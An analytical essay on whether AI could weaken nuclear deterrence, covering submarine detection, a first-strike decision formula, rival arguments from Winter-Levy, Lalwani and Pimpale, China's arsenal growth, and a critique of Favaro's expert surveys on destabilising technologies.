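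The exact noise of an American submarine is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class. Under the simple spreading rule, a submarine at the top of that range could be detected from ten times as far away as one at the bottom. Nobody outside the navies concerned can do the calculation well, which counts against confident claims on either side. Ludvik similarly argues that Cold War data can show how vulnerable submarines were then and suggest how vulnerable they could be, but can't establish their vulnerability today.

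Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection the year before. The physicist Alvin Saperstein had written that, given the known laws of physics, no improvement in sensors and command systems could prevent retaliation by submarines deep in the ocean. They replied that people had been wrong before to think submarines inherently secure and would probably be wrong again. New American submarines have to evade the sensors that Russia and China will build over the next 30 to 40 years. Russian and Chinese submarines have a harder task, because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

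Snyder and Pelopidas have the better argument about today's American submarines. Lieber and Press offer no evidence that anyone can follow these submarines, which are now so quiet that signal processing would have to improve a great deal to restore the detection ranges of the 1960s. The point about 40-year service lives is harder to dismiss, because much of a submarine's noise is set when it is designed, while its enemies can update their software every month.

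### Why geography matters

The search area is smaller if submarines must pass through narrow waters. The early Soviet fleet had to pass through the Greenland–Iceland gap, and China's submarines must similarly cross the island chain from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines to reach the open Pacific. An enemy can place hydrophones and patrols near the straits and wait. American submarines leave from coasts that directly face deep ocean, with no comparable hostile barrier.

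Submarines with longer-range missiles can stay near home and avoid the straits. There, friendly ships, aircraft and noisy shallow water help protect them, but the enemy knows roughly which sea to search. A fleet in such a bastion therefore relies less on the size of the search area, and more on its defenders keeping searchers out, than a fleet that can use most of an ocean.

The number of submarines at sea also affects how vulnerable a fleet is. Britain and France each normally keep at least one missile submarine on patrol. If only one is out and the others are in port, an enemy has to find just that vessel to threaten the whole submarine force. If each submarine at sea had an independent 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance of an enemy finding every submarine on patrol would fall from 1 in 2 with one at sea to 1 in 256 with eight.

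## How certainty and fear of exposure shape the decision to strike

A nuclear force may be vulnerable to a first strike, its owner may fear that it is, and an attacker may believe it could destroy the force. Any one of these can be true without the other two, and each leads governments to behave differently, but writers on AI often treat them as a single condition.

### Vulnerability, fear and belief

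If the software that carries a state's launch orders has a flaw that would let an intruder block them, the state's forces are vulnerable, but nobody acts differently until someone finds the flaw. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such flaws may already exist in nuclear networks.

A state can also fear an attack that its enemy has no means of carrying out. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but Khrushchev boasted that missiles were rolling off the assembly line "like sausages". As pimpale recounts, Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", and their leaders worried that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. The United States began keeping some bombers constantly in the air, hurried the development of the Minuteman missile and built warning radars in the far north.

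Attackers can also be wrong. If a program has counted well-made dummies as launchers, a commander may believe the target list is complete while the real launchers are safe in a tunnel. Even careful estimates depend on assumptions. Pimpale mentions a secret American study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but nobody could have confirmed this without starting a war.

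AI is likely to widen the gaps between vulnerability, fear and belief, because rivals cannot see much of what it does. Winter-Levy points out that other states would notice sensors spread across the oceans or a large new missile defence, but might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing data it already collected. A state could therefore be exposed without knowing it, and a state whose forces were still well hidden would have no good way to reassure itself.

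Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn were early to stress the importance of perception. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they argued that AI could upset nuclear stability without controlling any weapon, if a state came to believe that an adversary's AI had put its own retaliatory forces at risk. Their paper drew on RAND workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, whose judgements could not show how states would actually behave, and there is still little evidence of that.

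### The attacker's threshold

Let q be the attacker's estimate of the probability that a first strike succeeds, V what the attacker gains if it does, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. On average, a strike pays only if

qV > (1 − q)D

so V has to be greater than D(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.9 the gain must exceed D/9, and at q = 0.99 it must exceed D/99. If D is ten million of the attacker's own citizens dead, the gain has to be worth more than 1.1 million deaths at 90 per cent confidence, and more than about 100,000 at 99 per cent.

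V is the benefit of a successful strike minus its costs, including the victims' deaths, fallout and the hatred of other countries. The formula assumes that the alternative to striking is peace. A leader who expects the enemy to strike anyway has a lower threshold.

When a leader's confidence that a strike would succeed rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the gain needed to justify the strike falls to an eleventh of what it was. An AI system could therefore make a strike much more tempting by making a leader surer of success, even if the true chance of success had hardly changed.

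Strategists disagree about whether a single figure for D makes sense. Winter-Levy describes two schools. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The other school, whose approach has long been US government policy, favours "damage limitation" and sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

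The first school holds that better tracking changes little until it is nearly perfect. In the second school's view, every extra launcher found reduces D, so a strike could become more attractive even if complete success were still impossible. But damage falls more slowly than the number of surviving warheads, because a retaliating state can aim its few remaining warheads at the largest cities.

### Why nobody can test the odds

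Engineers normally learn how reliable a system is by using it many times. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 100 attempts, they need about 300 successes in a row. Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a major nuclear power, and nobody can rehearse one against the real target.

A state can test some of the parts, for example by comparing its software's estimates of a submarine's position with later sightings. Such a test shows how well the software works against an adversary's peacetime behaviour, but not against countermeasures the adversary has saved for war. Cyber weapons are just as hard to test. Winter-Levy notes that trying malware on an enemy's command network could look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system.

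Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. That certainty would require the system to have defeated every countermeasure, and the president would have to decide whether to believe it had.

Suppose the system estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that China has fooled it, in which case the strike would fail. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and the gain required to justify a strike rises from D/99 to about D/8. Even if the system reported 100 per cent, the overall chance would be only 90 per cent. Once the system's estimate is this high, raising it further makes little difference unless the president also trusts the system more.

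Geist later argued that AI favours deception, and so acts as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". His view gives presidents a reason to keep that doubt. The possibility of deception protects a state only if its enemy's leaders take it seriously. A president who had watched the same system make correct predictions for years might set the chance of deception far below one in ten, even though none of those predictions tested the system against a state fighting for survival.

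### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case that deterrence will survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They consider three ways to disarm a rival: destroying its weapons, disabling its command systems and intercepting the missiles it fires back. On destroying weapons, they point to the tracking problems and cheap countermeasures that MacDonald studied.

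Disabling command systems would keep the order to fire from reaching weapons that were still intact. According to Lalwani, the American system alone has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts or break into networks, but it would not help a bomb reach a bunker 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference but also the hardest to judge, because AI will also help defenders find and repair flaws. A cyber attack might be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons arrived.

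Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. Accounts of how it worked differ, but pimpale says it passed launch authority to people in a bunker if nobody could reach the leadership. An attacker would have to defeat these arrangements as well as the ordinary chain of command.

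An attacker's missile defences would face only the missiles that survived its first strike, but present defences are weak even for that task. pimpale counts 44 American interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each incoming missile would use up all 44 on 11 missiles. If the shots failed independently, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 got through.

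AI could improve these odds by calculating trajectories faster and helping to tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy expects the attacker to keep the advantage, because decoys often cost much less than interceptors and the attacker controls what its decoys look like in tests. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

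Winter-Levy and Lalwani add political reasons for restraint. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the United States then had few bombs and its leaders did not have to worry that a rival's software might soon make them defenceless.

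The interview also mentions Geist's argument that some tracking problems may be too hard for any computer to solve. Winter-Levy does not go that far, and caution is warranted because an attacker does not need an exact solution if an approximate one finds the targets often enough.

### Pimpale's case that a large AI lead could end it

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument on the other side. It contends that the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been matters of cost. If AI made satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough, a state could build them in numbers that no government can now afford.

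The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still pays $1 million per missile, the state with better AI could stop new missiles for less than its rival spends building them.

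That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. Pimpale's main forecast is that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down only to the price of the missile. The attacker would still lose if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile or decoy.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on making products and providing services. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require the remaining costs to drop by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

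That is possible. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, and military products cost more still because of paperwork and security clearances. But these accounts are better evidence that costs could fall a lot than that they could fall enough to reverse the competition.

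Pimpale also argues that greater accuracy could make a strike politically easier. Very small warheads that landed within metres of their targets might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, with little or no fallout. In the formula, fewer deaths and less fallout raise V by reducing the drawbacks of a successful strike, but they do not make success more certain.

### How fast each side can adapt

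The disagreement depends heavily on how fast AI progresses compared with countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly assume that rivals will have time to notice new capabilities and respond. They concede that very rapid progress could open "windows of vulnerability" and say governments should take this possibility seriously. Pimpale assumes that one country gains a large lead, and the blog post estimates that the leading country could then build the necessary systems in two to five years. Because its AI would be better at research, that country could also answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise another.

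Some defences take a long time to change. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. The paper recommends preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but acknowledges that this could cause an arms race.

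*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the same danger. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a century's progress would occur by 2040, before the last Columbia-class submarine had made its first patrol. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and physics still limits detection, but the example supports Lieber and Press's point about submarines' long service lives.

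Other countermeasures, such as nets and radio silence, take days or months to put in place. These cheap measures are the best reason to agree with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least for large countries with mobile missiles. They help less if the weak point is the noise from a submarine's hull, because nobody can redesign a hull during a crisis.

The required lead is also much longer than the current American lead over China, which the pimpale post put at about seven months. Unless that lead grew, China could obtain today's best American capabilities long before a two-to-five-year building programme was finished. pimpale thinks the lead might grow, because governments may become more secretive and better AI can speed up AI research. Russia has no comparable AI industry and would be easier to outpace, but it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

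Secrecy would help an attacker avoid countermeasures. pimpale suggests that a state could disguise orbiting weapons, for example as a data centre. But 100,000 interceptors would be difficult to hide, and secrecy would make realistic tests even harder. Building openly would allow more testing and might frighten a rival into submission, but it would give the rival years to respond.

### What a frightened defender does

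Pimpale expects that if governments believe AI could weaken their deterrents, even before it can, they will have reasons to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. They might also attack satellites or sabotage a rival's AI industry. Each response could reduce an attacker's chance of success, but several make an accidental war more likely.

Launch on warning mainly protects missiles in silos. It leaves leaders little time to check a warning, especially if the attack comes from a submarine near the coast. A state that worries about such an attack has a reason to make decisions even faster, or to let someone other than the national leader make them.

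The United States has been confident enough in its other weapons not to rely on launch on warning. Under a 1981 presidential directive, the country would not rely on irrevocable launches on warning, though it wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure of this. In 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information that a massive air and space attack had crossed its border.

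Dispersal makes mobile weapons harder to find, but it puts more nuclear missiles on public roads. Winter-Levy warns that driving them faster or restricting their communications would increase the risk of accidents.

Delegating launch authority allows a state to launch its nuclear weapons even if its leader is killed or cut off. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe the American president's sole authority to launch as a possible single point of failure. They suggest that a government afraid of assassination by AI-guided drones might give this authority to more people, or even build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch.

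Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would substantially increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. If 20 commanders could each launch alone, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching wrongly, the combined risk would be about 1 in 500 per year. An automatic system would remove the commanders, but any failure to send the cancellation could start a war. According to pimpale, Soviet officials considered full automation and rejected it as too dangerous.

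The larger the arsenal, the more an attacker must stand to gain to justify a strike. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance against each weapon had a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Against a force of 20, the chance would be 82 per cent. With 100 weapons instead of 20, the gain needed rises from less than a quarter of D to about 1.7 times D. But larger arsenals are expensive, and the rival may see the new weapons as preparation for a first strike.

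### China as a test case

China seems to have adopted several of these responses at once. The Pentagon estimated that China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025, and expected 1,000 or more by 2030. China has also built large early-warning radars and launched satellites that probably detect missile launches, according to pimpale. A Chinese military document says that China could retaliate after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads explode.

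*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and command chain are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its number of warheads. This makes sense because a government might build more warheads for status, to threaten its neighbours or to survive an attack, while early-warning satellites are most useful to a state that expects a missile attack.

China's new silos also fit this explanation, because a state that has lost confidence in hiding its weapons might reasonably choose both silos and early warning. It would then depend less on defeating an enemy's tracking software and more on the accuracy of its own warnings. If China launched on a false warning, it would break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

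It is much harder to show that fear of AI caused the build-up. China's renewed work on early warning began in the 2010s, before today's most capable AI systems existed. American missile accuracy, missile defences and ordinary surveillance could all have caused the same worry. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) offers a broader explanation, based on Chinese sources which suggest that the size and shape of the force have followed leaders' judgements about who the main adversary is. Many people in Washington instead see a sprint towards parity with the United States.

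China's earlier history also shows that a state may do little about its own vulnerability. Some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010, yet for decades it kept a small arsenal and invested little in early warning. The military imbalance alone therefore cannot explain why China later changed this policy. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the two countries' nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design does. If so, better American surveillance could provoke a Chinese response even if Washington did not intend to use it for a first strike.

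### Whether confident states take fewer risks with AI

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems, because they need extra speed less and can reject unreliable software. States that fear a disarming attack may accept more risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation more tempting than the United States does.

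American behaviour supports the claim. Senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system, and in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber, while Russians have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers and the Poseidon torpedo.

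Russia is an awkward example, however, because its arsenal is huge and varied. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its weak conventional forces, which is different from doubt about its ability to retaliate. Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both authoritarian, so their choices could reflect that distrust instead.

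China provides some evidence against the claim. It has had less reason than the United States to feel sure of its second strike, yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France, with much smaller arsenals than the United States, have made similar commitments. These promises do not disprove the claim, because they are difficult to verify and still allow AI in warning and intelligence. Horowitz acknowledges that AI has not been in nuclear systems long enough to test the theory properly.

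Even if Horowitz is right, making one state more confident will not necessarily make both sides safer. The United States could keep AI away from its own launch decisions while using it to track Chinese launchers. If China then feared for its forces, it might delegate launch authority or trust an unreliable warning system.

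## Favaro's 2021 expert survey of ten technologies

Most of the arguments so far come from analysts reasoning about one kind of weapon or sensor at a time. For *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Marina Favaro tried to compare ten technologies on the same scale by asking 61 specialists how, over the following ten years, each would affect a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state. The survey covered only what might escalate an existing crisis to nuclear use, not what might start one.

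### How the survey worked

Favaro narrowed 21 technologies from a pilot study to ten, using Acton's four kinds of non-nuclear technology that make crises less stable: precise conventional weapons, attacks on NC3, missile interceptors and information-gathering. Favaro added a fifth category, Rebecca Hersman's "wormhole" escalation, in which a minor conflict jumps to a strategic one without the steps in between.

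The scoring followed STREAM, the Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology, which RAND researchers developed for transport planning. STREAM separates the effect a technology would have if people used it from the obstacles to using it. Respondents answered 14 questions about each technology they scored, eight on impact and six on feasibility.

Five of the impact questions went into the headline score:

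- Could the technology deliver a disarming first strike, or help to?
- Would it strengthen or erode NC3?
- Would it increase or reduce decision time and awareness of the situation?
- How far could it spread false information?
- Are there credible defences against it?

Favaro left the other three questions out of the average because they followed up on the first-strike question and overlapped with it. The feasibility score averaged ratings of five possible barriers to British adoption: money, staff and training, regulation, ethics and law, and technical difficulty. The experts separately rated each technology's maturity in Britain from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in operation).

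The respondents answered the survey in January and February 2021. Fifty-eight per cent of them identified with the policy community and 42 per cent with science and technology.

Two technologies can have the same average score but differ on individual questions, so Favaro also grouped the technologies by their scores on each question, using k-means clustering. The program treats each technology as a point whose coordinates are its scores. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and Favaro settled on four. The program picks k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

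The output shows which technologies belong together but gives no reasons. Favaro therefore held a video session with seven of the respondents in March 2021 to work out what the members of each group had in common. The four clusters are:

- **Distort:** technologies that interrupt or falsify information.
- **Compress:** technologies that speed up a conflict and leave less time to decide.
- **Thwart:** technologies that could blunt a nuclear attack.
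- **Illuminate:** technologies that give leaders more and better information.

| Technology | Cluster | Impact | Feasibility | Maturity in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic anti-satellite weapons | Compress | 3.84 | 2.68 | 2.33 |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | Distort | 3.75 | 3.68 | 5.57 |
| Hypersonic missiles | Compress | 3.73 | 3.30 | 2.68 |
| Deepfakes | Distort | 3.71 | 3.62 | 7.00 |
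| AI-powered cyber operations | Compress | 3.69 | 3.05 | 5.67 |
| Satellites that approach other satellites | Compress | 3.58 | 3.29 | 5.00 |
| Swarm robotics | Compress | 3.20 | 3.23 | 4.75 |
| Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | Thwart | 2.83 | 3.41 | 3.77 |
| AI for ISR | Illuminate | 2.75 | 3.74 | 5.57 |
| Small satellites for ISR | Illuminate | 2.44 | 4.29 | 8.20 |

Deepfakes are realistic forgeries of audio or video. Jamming blocks a satellite's signals with interference, and spoofing sends false signals to a receiver. Kinetic anti-satellite weapons destroy a satellite by hitting it.

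Favaro tested whether technologies in different clusters had significantly different scores and found that they always did. This is weaker support for the clusters than it sounds, because the program had formed them by grouping technologies with similar scores. A test on the same data would therefore tend to find differences even if the clusters had no deeper meaning.

### Why the distort cluster came out as the most worrying

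The survey's 14 questions did not include one about which technology worried respondents most. Favaro ranked the distort cluster first because it combined high impact with high feasibility. Kinetic anti-satellite weapons had the highest impact score but the lowest feasibility score. Multiplying the two scores, which Favaro did not do, puts jamming and spoofing (13.8) and deepfakes (13.4) ahead of anti-satellite weapons, which tie with AI for ISR at 10.3.

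The distort and compress clusters barely differ in average impact, at 3.73 and 3.61. Without swarm robotics, compress would average 3.71. The clusters differ more in feasibility, where distort averages 3.65 and compress 3.11.

However, the survey assessed feasibility for Britain. Favaro notes that the United States, Russia, China and India had all successfully tested kinetic anti-satellite weapons, and that the first three had hypersonic missiles. The low maturity scores for both technologies describe British programmes. In a crisis Britain would also face its adversary's weapons, and British budgets and legal advice do not constrain Russia. Favaro reasonably suggests that what is feasible for Britain is probably feasible for NATO, but technologies that are hard for Britain may be easier for other states. A survey about Russian capabilities might well have ranked anti-satellite weapons above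 deepfakes.

Later accounts of the survey blurred this point. In written evidence to Parliament, Favaro and Williams (2021) called the distort technologies the most impactful and the most likely to be developed "by the UK and other international actors". But respondents had rated barriers only for the UK, and they gave both illuminate technologies higher feasibility scores than the distort technologies. The evidence also listed only nine of the ten technologies, omitting kinetic anti-satellite weapons, which had the highest impact score.

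The university's press release, *Emerging technologies could risk catastrophic nuclear escalation* (2021), mixes the survey results with Favaro's own warning that leaders who distrust their intelligence might strike blindly. Survey respondents did not score that warning.

### What respondents expected of AI for ISR

Of the ten technologies, respondents thought only AI for ISR and small satellites could both strengthen and erode NC3, and both lengthen and shorten decision time. Favaro explains that AI can give leaders a fuller picture sooner by sifting sensor data quickly. But it also adds a complicated component that an enemy might deceive, and its operators may not notice its errors.

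On balance, respondents expected both technologies to help, particularly if manufacturers addressed security at the design stage. They also thought neither was likely to provoke a nuclear response by itself.

However, the benefits they had in mind were for the state using the technology, not for a rival whose launchers it might find. One follow-up question asked whether a technology would improve first-strike capabilities so much that an adversary would be more likely to launch first, but the answers did not count towards the impact score. Favaro acknowledges that a scoring exercise cannot easily capture how each side reacts to the other. The favourable result for AI is therefore some evidence about warning and awareness, but very little about what happens when a state fears that its hidden forces are exposed.

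The survey scored the technologies one at a time, so its scores also leave out the danger of combining them. Respondents remarked that the illuminate technologies underpin and enable the distort ones. False satellite data may do more harm if a program turns it into a confident assessment.

### What the impact score measures

Favaro's impact scores mix the size of an effect with its direction. Favaro reversed some of the answers so that 5 always meant high impact. On questions where a technology could help or harm, such as the one about NC3, a helpful effect therefore lowers the score. This means the "lower impact" label for AI for ISR does not show that respondents thought it would make little difference.

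Suppose 20 respondents rate a technology's effect on NC3 from −3 (greatly strengthens it) to +3 (greatly erodes it), and an analyst converts the answers to a scale from 1 to 5. If all 20 answer 0, the average is 3. If ten answer −3 and ten answer +3, the average is also 3, although everyone expects a large effect. If all 20 answer −3, the average is 1, the lowest possible "impact", although everyone expects the technology to greatly strengthen NC3.

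So the score is closer to a measure of net harm. That suits a study meant to find the most dangerous technologies, but "impact" is a poor name for it. The score of 2.75 for AI for ISR could reflect mild benefits, or large benefits and large harms that partly cancel out. Respondents' comments suggest the latter. Favaro's later article, *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (2021), presents the illuminate cluster as an opportunity to make crises more stable, which would make no sense if its effects were small.

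The choice of questions also affects the ranking. One of the five questions was how far a technology could spread false information, which deepfakes are designed to do. The first-strike question may have counted for less than the others, because Favaro scored yes-or-no answers from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 5. If the first-strike answers were averaged without rescaling, they could change a technology's score by at most 0.2, while each of the other questions could change it by up to 0.8. The fear that AI will expose hidden forces could then have had very little effect on the ranking.

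### How much weight the numbers can bear

Favaro found respondents through personal networks and those of colleagues at King's, and acknowledges that the sample is not representative. Respondents scored only the technologies they considered themselves expert in, 3.8 each on average. That is an average of about 23 people per technology, though some may have had far fewer.

The survey had so few respondents that small differences in scores mean little. If individual scores for a technology had a standard deviation of 0.7, the margin of error on the difference between two technologies would be about 0.4. The top six impact scores all lie within 0.26 of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. AI for ISR scored almost one point below deepfakes, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

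Respondents could choose which technologies to score, so they did not have to guess about subjects outside their expertise. But this also meant that a different group scored each technology, and people who have spent years on a subject may overrate its importance. Favaro warns that experts are susceptible to hype. In the follow-up session, respondents complained of hype about hypersonic missiles, yet these missiles received the third-highest impact score in the survey.

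Favaro also left out future countermeasures by asking only about defences already in place. States could develop new ones within ten years, and, as the earlier sections showed, the safety of mobile missiles depends heavily on countermeasures.

### The 2022 follow-up

A second survey fixed some of these problems. In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) asked 30 experts about twelve technologies in the United States, Russia and China up to 2040. For most effects, they asked for separate ratings, from 0 to 5, of how much a technology could strengthen stability and how much it could weaken it. The separate ratings distinguished a technology with large effects in both directions from one with no effect.

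The category closest to AI for ISR also included command, control, communications and computers. Respondents expected it to strengthen crisis stability and arms race stability (the absence of reasons to build more or better nuclear weapons) more than weaken them. Its strengthening and weakening scores were close, and Favaro and colleagues describe it as the most "neutral" of the twelve. Respondents thought a clearer picture could prevent inadvertent escalation, but they worried about deception, software errors, shorter decision times and operators who defer to the machine.

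Respondents also still worried about false information, and put AI for information warfare, which includes deepfakes, among the technologies most likely to destabilise a crisis. But the clusters changed. Information warfare was now grouped with anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and directed energy weapons, although the earlier survey had put directed energy weapons alone in a low-impact cluster. AI for intelligence and command was grouped with AI for cyber operations and AI for weapons. The two surveys used different lists of technologies and different questions, so the clusters reflect the design of each survey as much as the technologies themselves.

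The agreement between the surveys is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because they shared a lead author and a method and both recruited through professional networks. The second survey was also smaller, with roughly 8,000 scores across 48 questions and twelve technologies, or about 14 answers per question for each technology.

All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America. Favaro and colleagues report that many of the effects they considered positive would strengthen stability only by making the United States or its allies militarily stronger. This seriously weakens the finding that AI for ISR helps stability. A Chinese officer might agree that American surveillance would work well and rate it as dangerous for that reason.

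*Mapping the Influence* (2024), a study of technology and arms control by the British think tank BASIC, estimated how much influence each trend would have if it developed to its full potential, rather than predicting dates. It also identified signs of rapid progress to watch for. BASIC then checked the analysis in interviews with experts from outside nuclear policy. The study addressed a different question from the survey, so it cannot confirm or refute the survey scores, but its results should go out of date more slowly.

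### Which assumptions about AI are out of date

Favaro recognised in 2021 that scoring AI meant guessing what it would be able to do in ten years. The report divided AI into "narrow" programs that do a single task, such as playing chess or recognising objects, and a general intelligence that was still some way off and that some scholars thought impossible. That division no longer describes the field, because a single model can now read reports, interpret images, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

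The score for AI-powered cyber operations is probably the most outdated. Respondents rated their feasibility at only 3.05, partly because they expected training requirements to limit their use. Favaro expected machines to search for vulnerabilities and write new malware only in the medium term. They can already do both, and a shortage of trained staff is now a much smaller obstacle. The legal barriers remain, but a rise of 0.6 in the feasibility score would make AI-powered cyber operations as feasible as the distort cluster, with almost the same impact.

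Deepfakes already seemed easy to make in 2021, when Favaro cited Zao, a phone app for making fake videos. The report defined deepfakes as manipulated audio and video, but AI models can now also produce documents, messages and satellite-style images. A forger can therefore supply several pieces of false evidence that support one another.

Respondents to the 2022 survey listed weak judgement and weak abductive reasoning (working out the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence) among the main technical barriers to using AI in intelligence work. Models have since improved greatly at both. Respondents also said that representative training data is hard to find, which remains a problem for nuclear warning.

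These scores were always likely to age quickly. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020, which found them fairly accurate overall but less so for technologies that gather and process information. It is less clear whether AI for ISR would score higher or lower today, because better reasoning makes it more useful both for checking a warning and for finding another state's launchers.

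## How compromised intelligence could lead to a mistaken first strike

The most serious warning in Favaro's 2021 report is that leaders who have to assume an enemy has compromised their means of collecting intelligence could end up "striking blindly, and potentially first, in a crisis". In the sentence before it, Favaro says that deepfakes slipped into classified data feeds could make people distrust what intelligence agencies conclude, and cites *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. The step from that distrust to a nuclear first strike is Favaro's own, as it has no footnote and did not come from the survey.

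Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, gave a similar warning in 1987. He wrote that the superpowers might become so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first, as Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recall in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Carter was concerned with command systems that might fail under attack, whereas Favaro is concerned with information that still arrives but that nobody can trust.

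### Four kinds of compromise

Leaders with compromised intelligence may be in any of four conditions, which call for different reactions.

| Condition | What has gone wrong | What the leader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | The leader believes a false picture, such as a forged report of an attack | Strike at a threat that does not exist |
| Blinded | The leader has no picture, because someone has cut off the sources | Take the silence for the start of an attack |
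| Distrustful | The picture is true, but the leader doubts it | Ignore a real warning or a real reassurance |
| Wrongly reassured | The leader believes that all is well when it is not | Stand firm with weapons that will not work |

Favaro's sentence combines two of these, distrust and blindness. Leaders who assume that their sources are compromised distrust their information, but in her sentence they strike "blindly", as though they had none. Distrust can build up over years without anyone planning a war, whereas a sudden blackout suggests that an attack is coming. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out that temporarily disabling a rival's command networks achieves little unless an attack on its weapons follows, because the victim will eventually recover and expect the worst. A leader who understands this and loses those networks has good reason to fear a strike.

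For compromised intelligence to cause a mistaken first strike by its victim, four things have to be true:

1. An adversary or a third party can corrupt the intelligence that leaders use.
2. The victim acts on the corrupted intelligence, or comes to suspect it, before anyone can settle the matter.
3. The false belief or the doubt pushes the leader towards striking and away from waiting.
4. The state's forces and procedures allow it to strike before the mistake comes to light.

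### Whether anyone can corrupt the intelligence

An enemy could tamper with intelligence by forging a recording, sending false signals to a satellite receiver, or breaking into a network and altering its data. It could also poison the examples used to train a recognition program, so that the program later misidentifies objects. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, concludes that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability. But armed forces that depend on a program to see and decide lose more when someone corrupts it.

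At least one nuclear power seems to have planned this kind of deception long before modern AI. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents on a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, it included ways to block Soviet communications just before an attack, and computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to aircraft and submarines. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay 2020) describes what appears to be the same programme. The Soviet Union learned of it through a spy in NATO and changed its communications procedures to repair the weakness.

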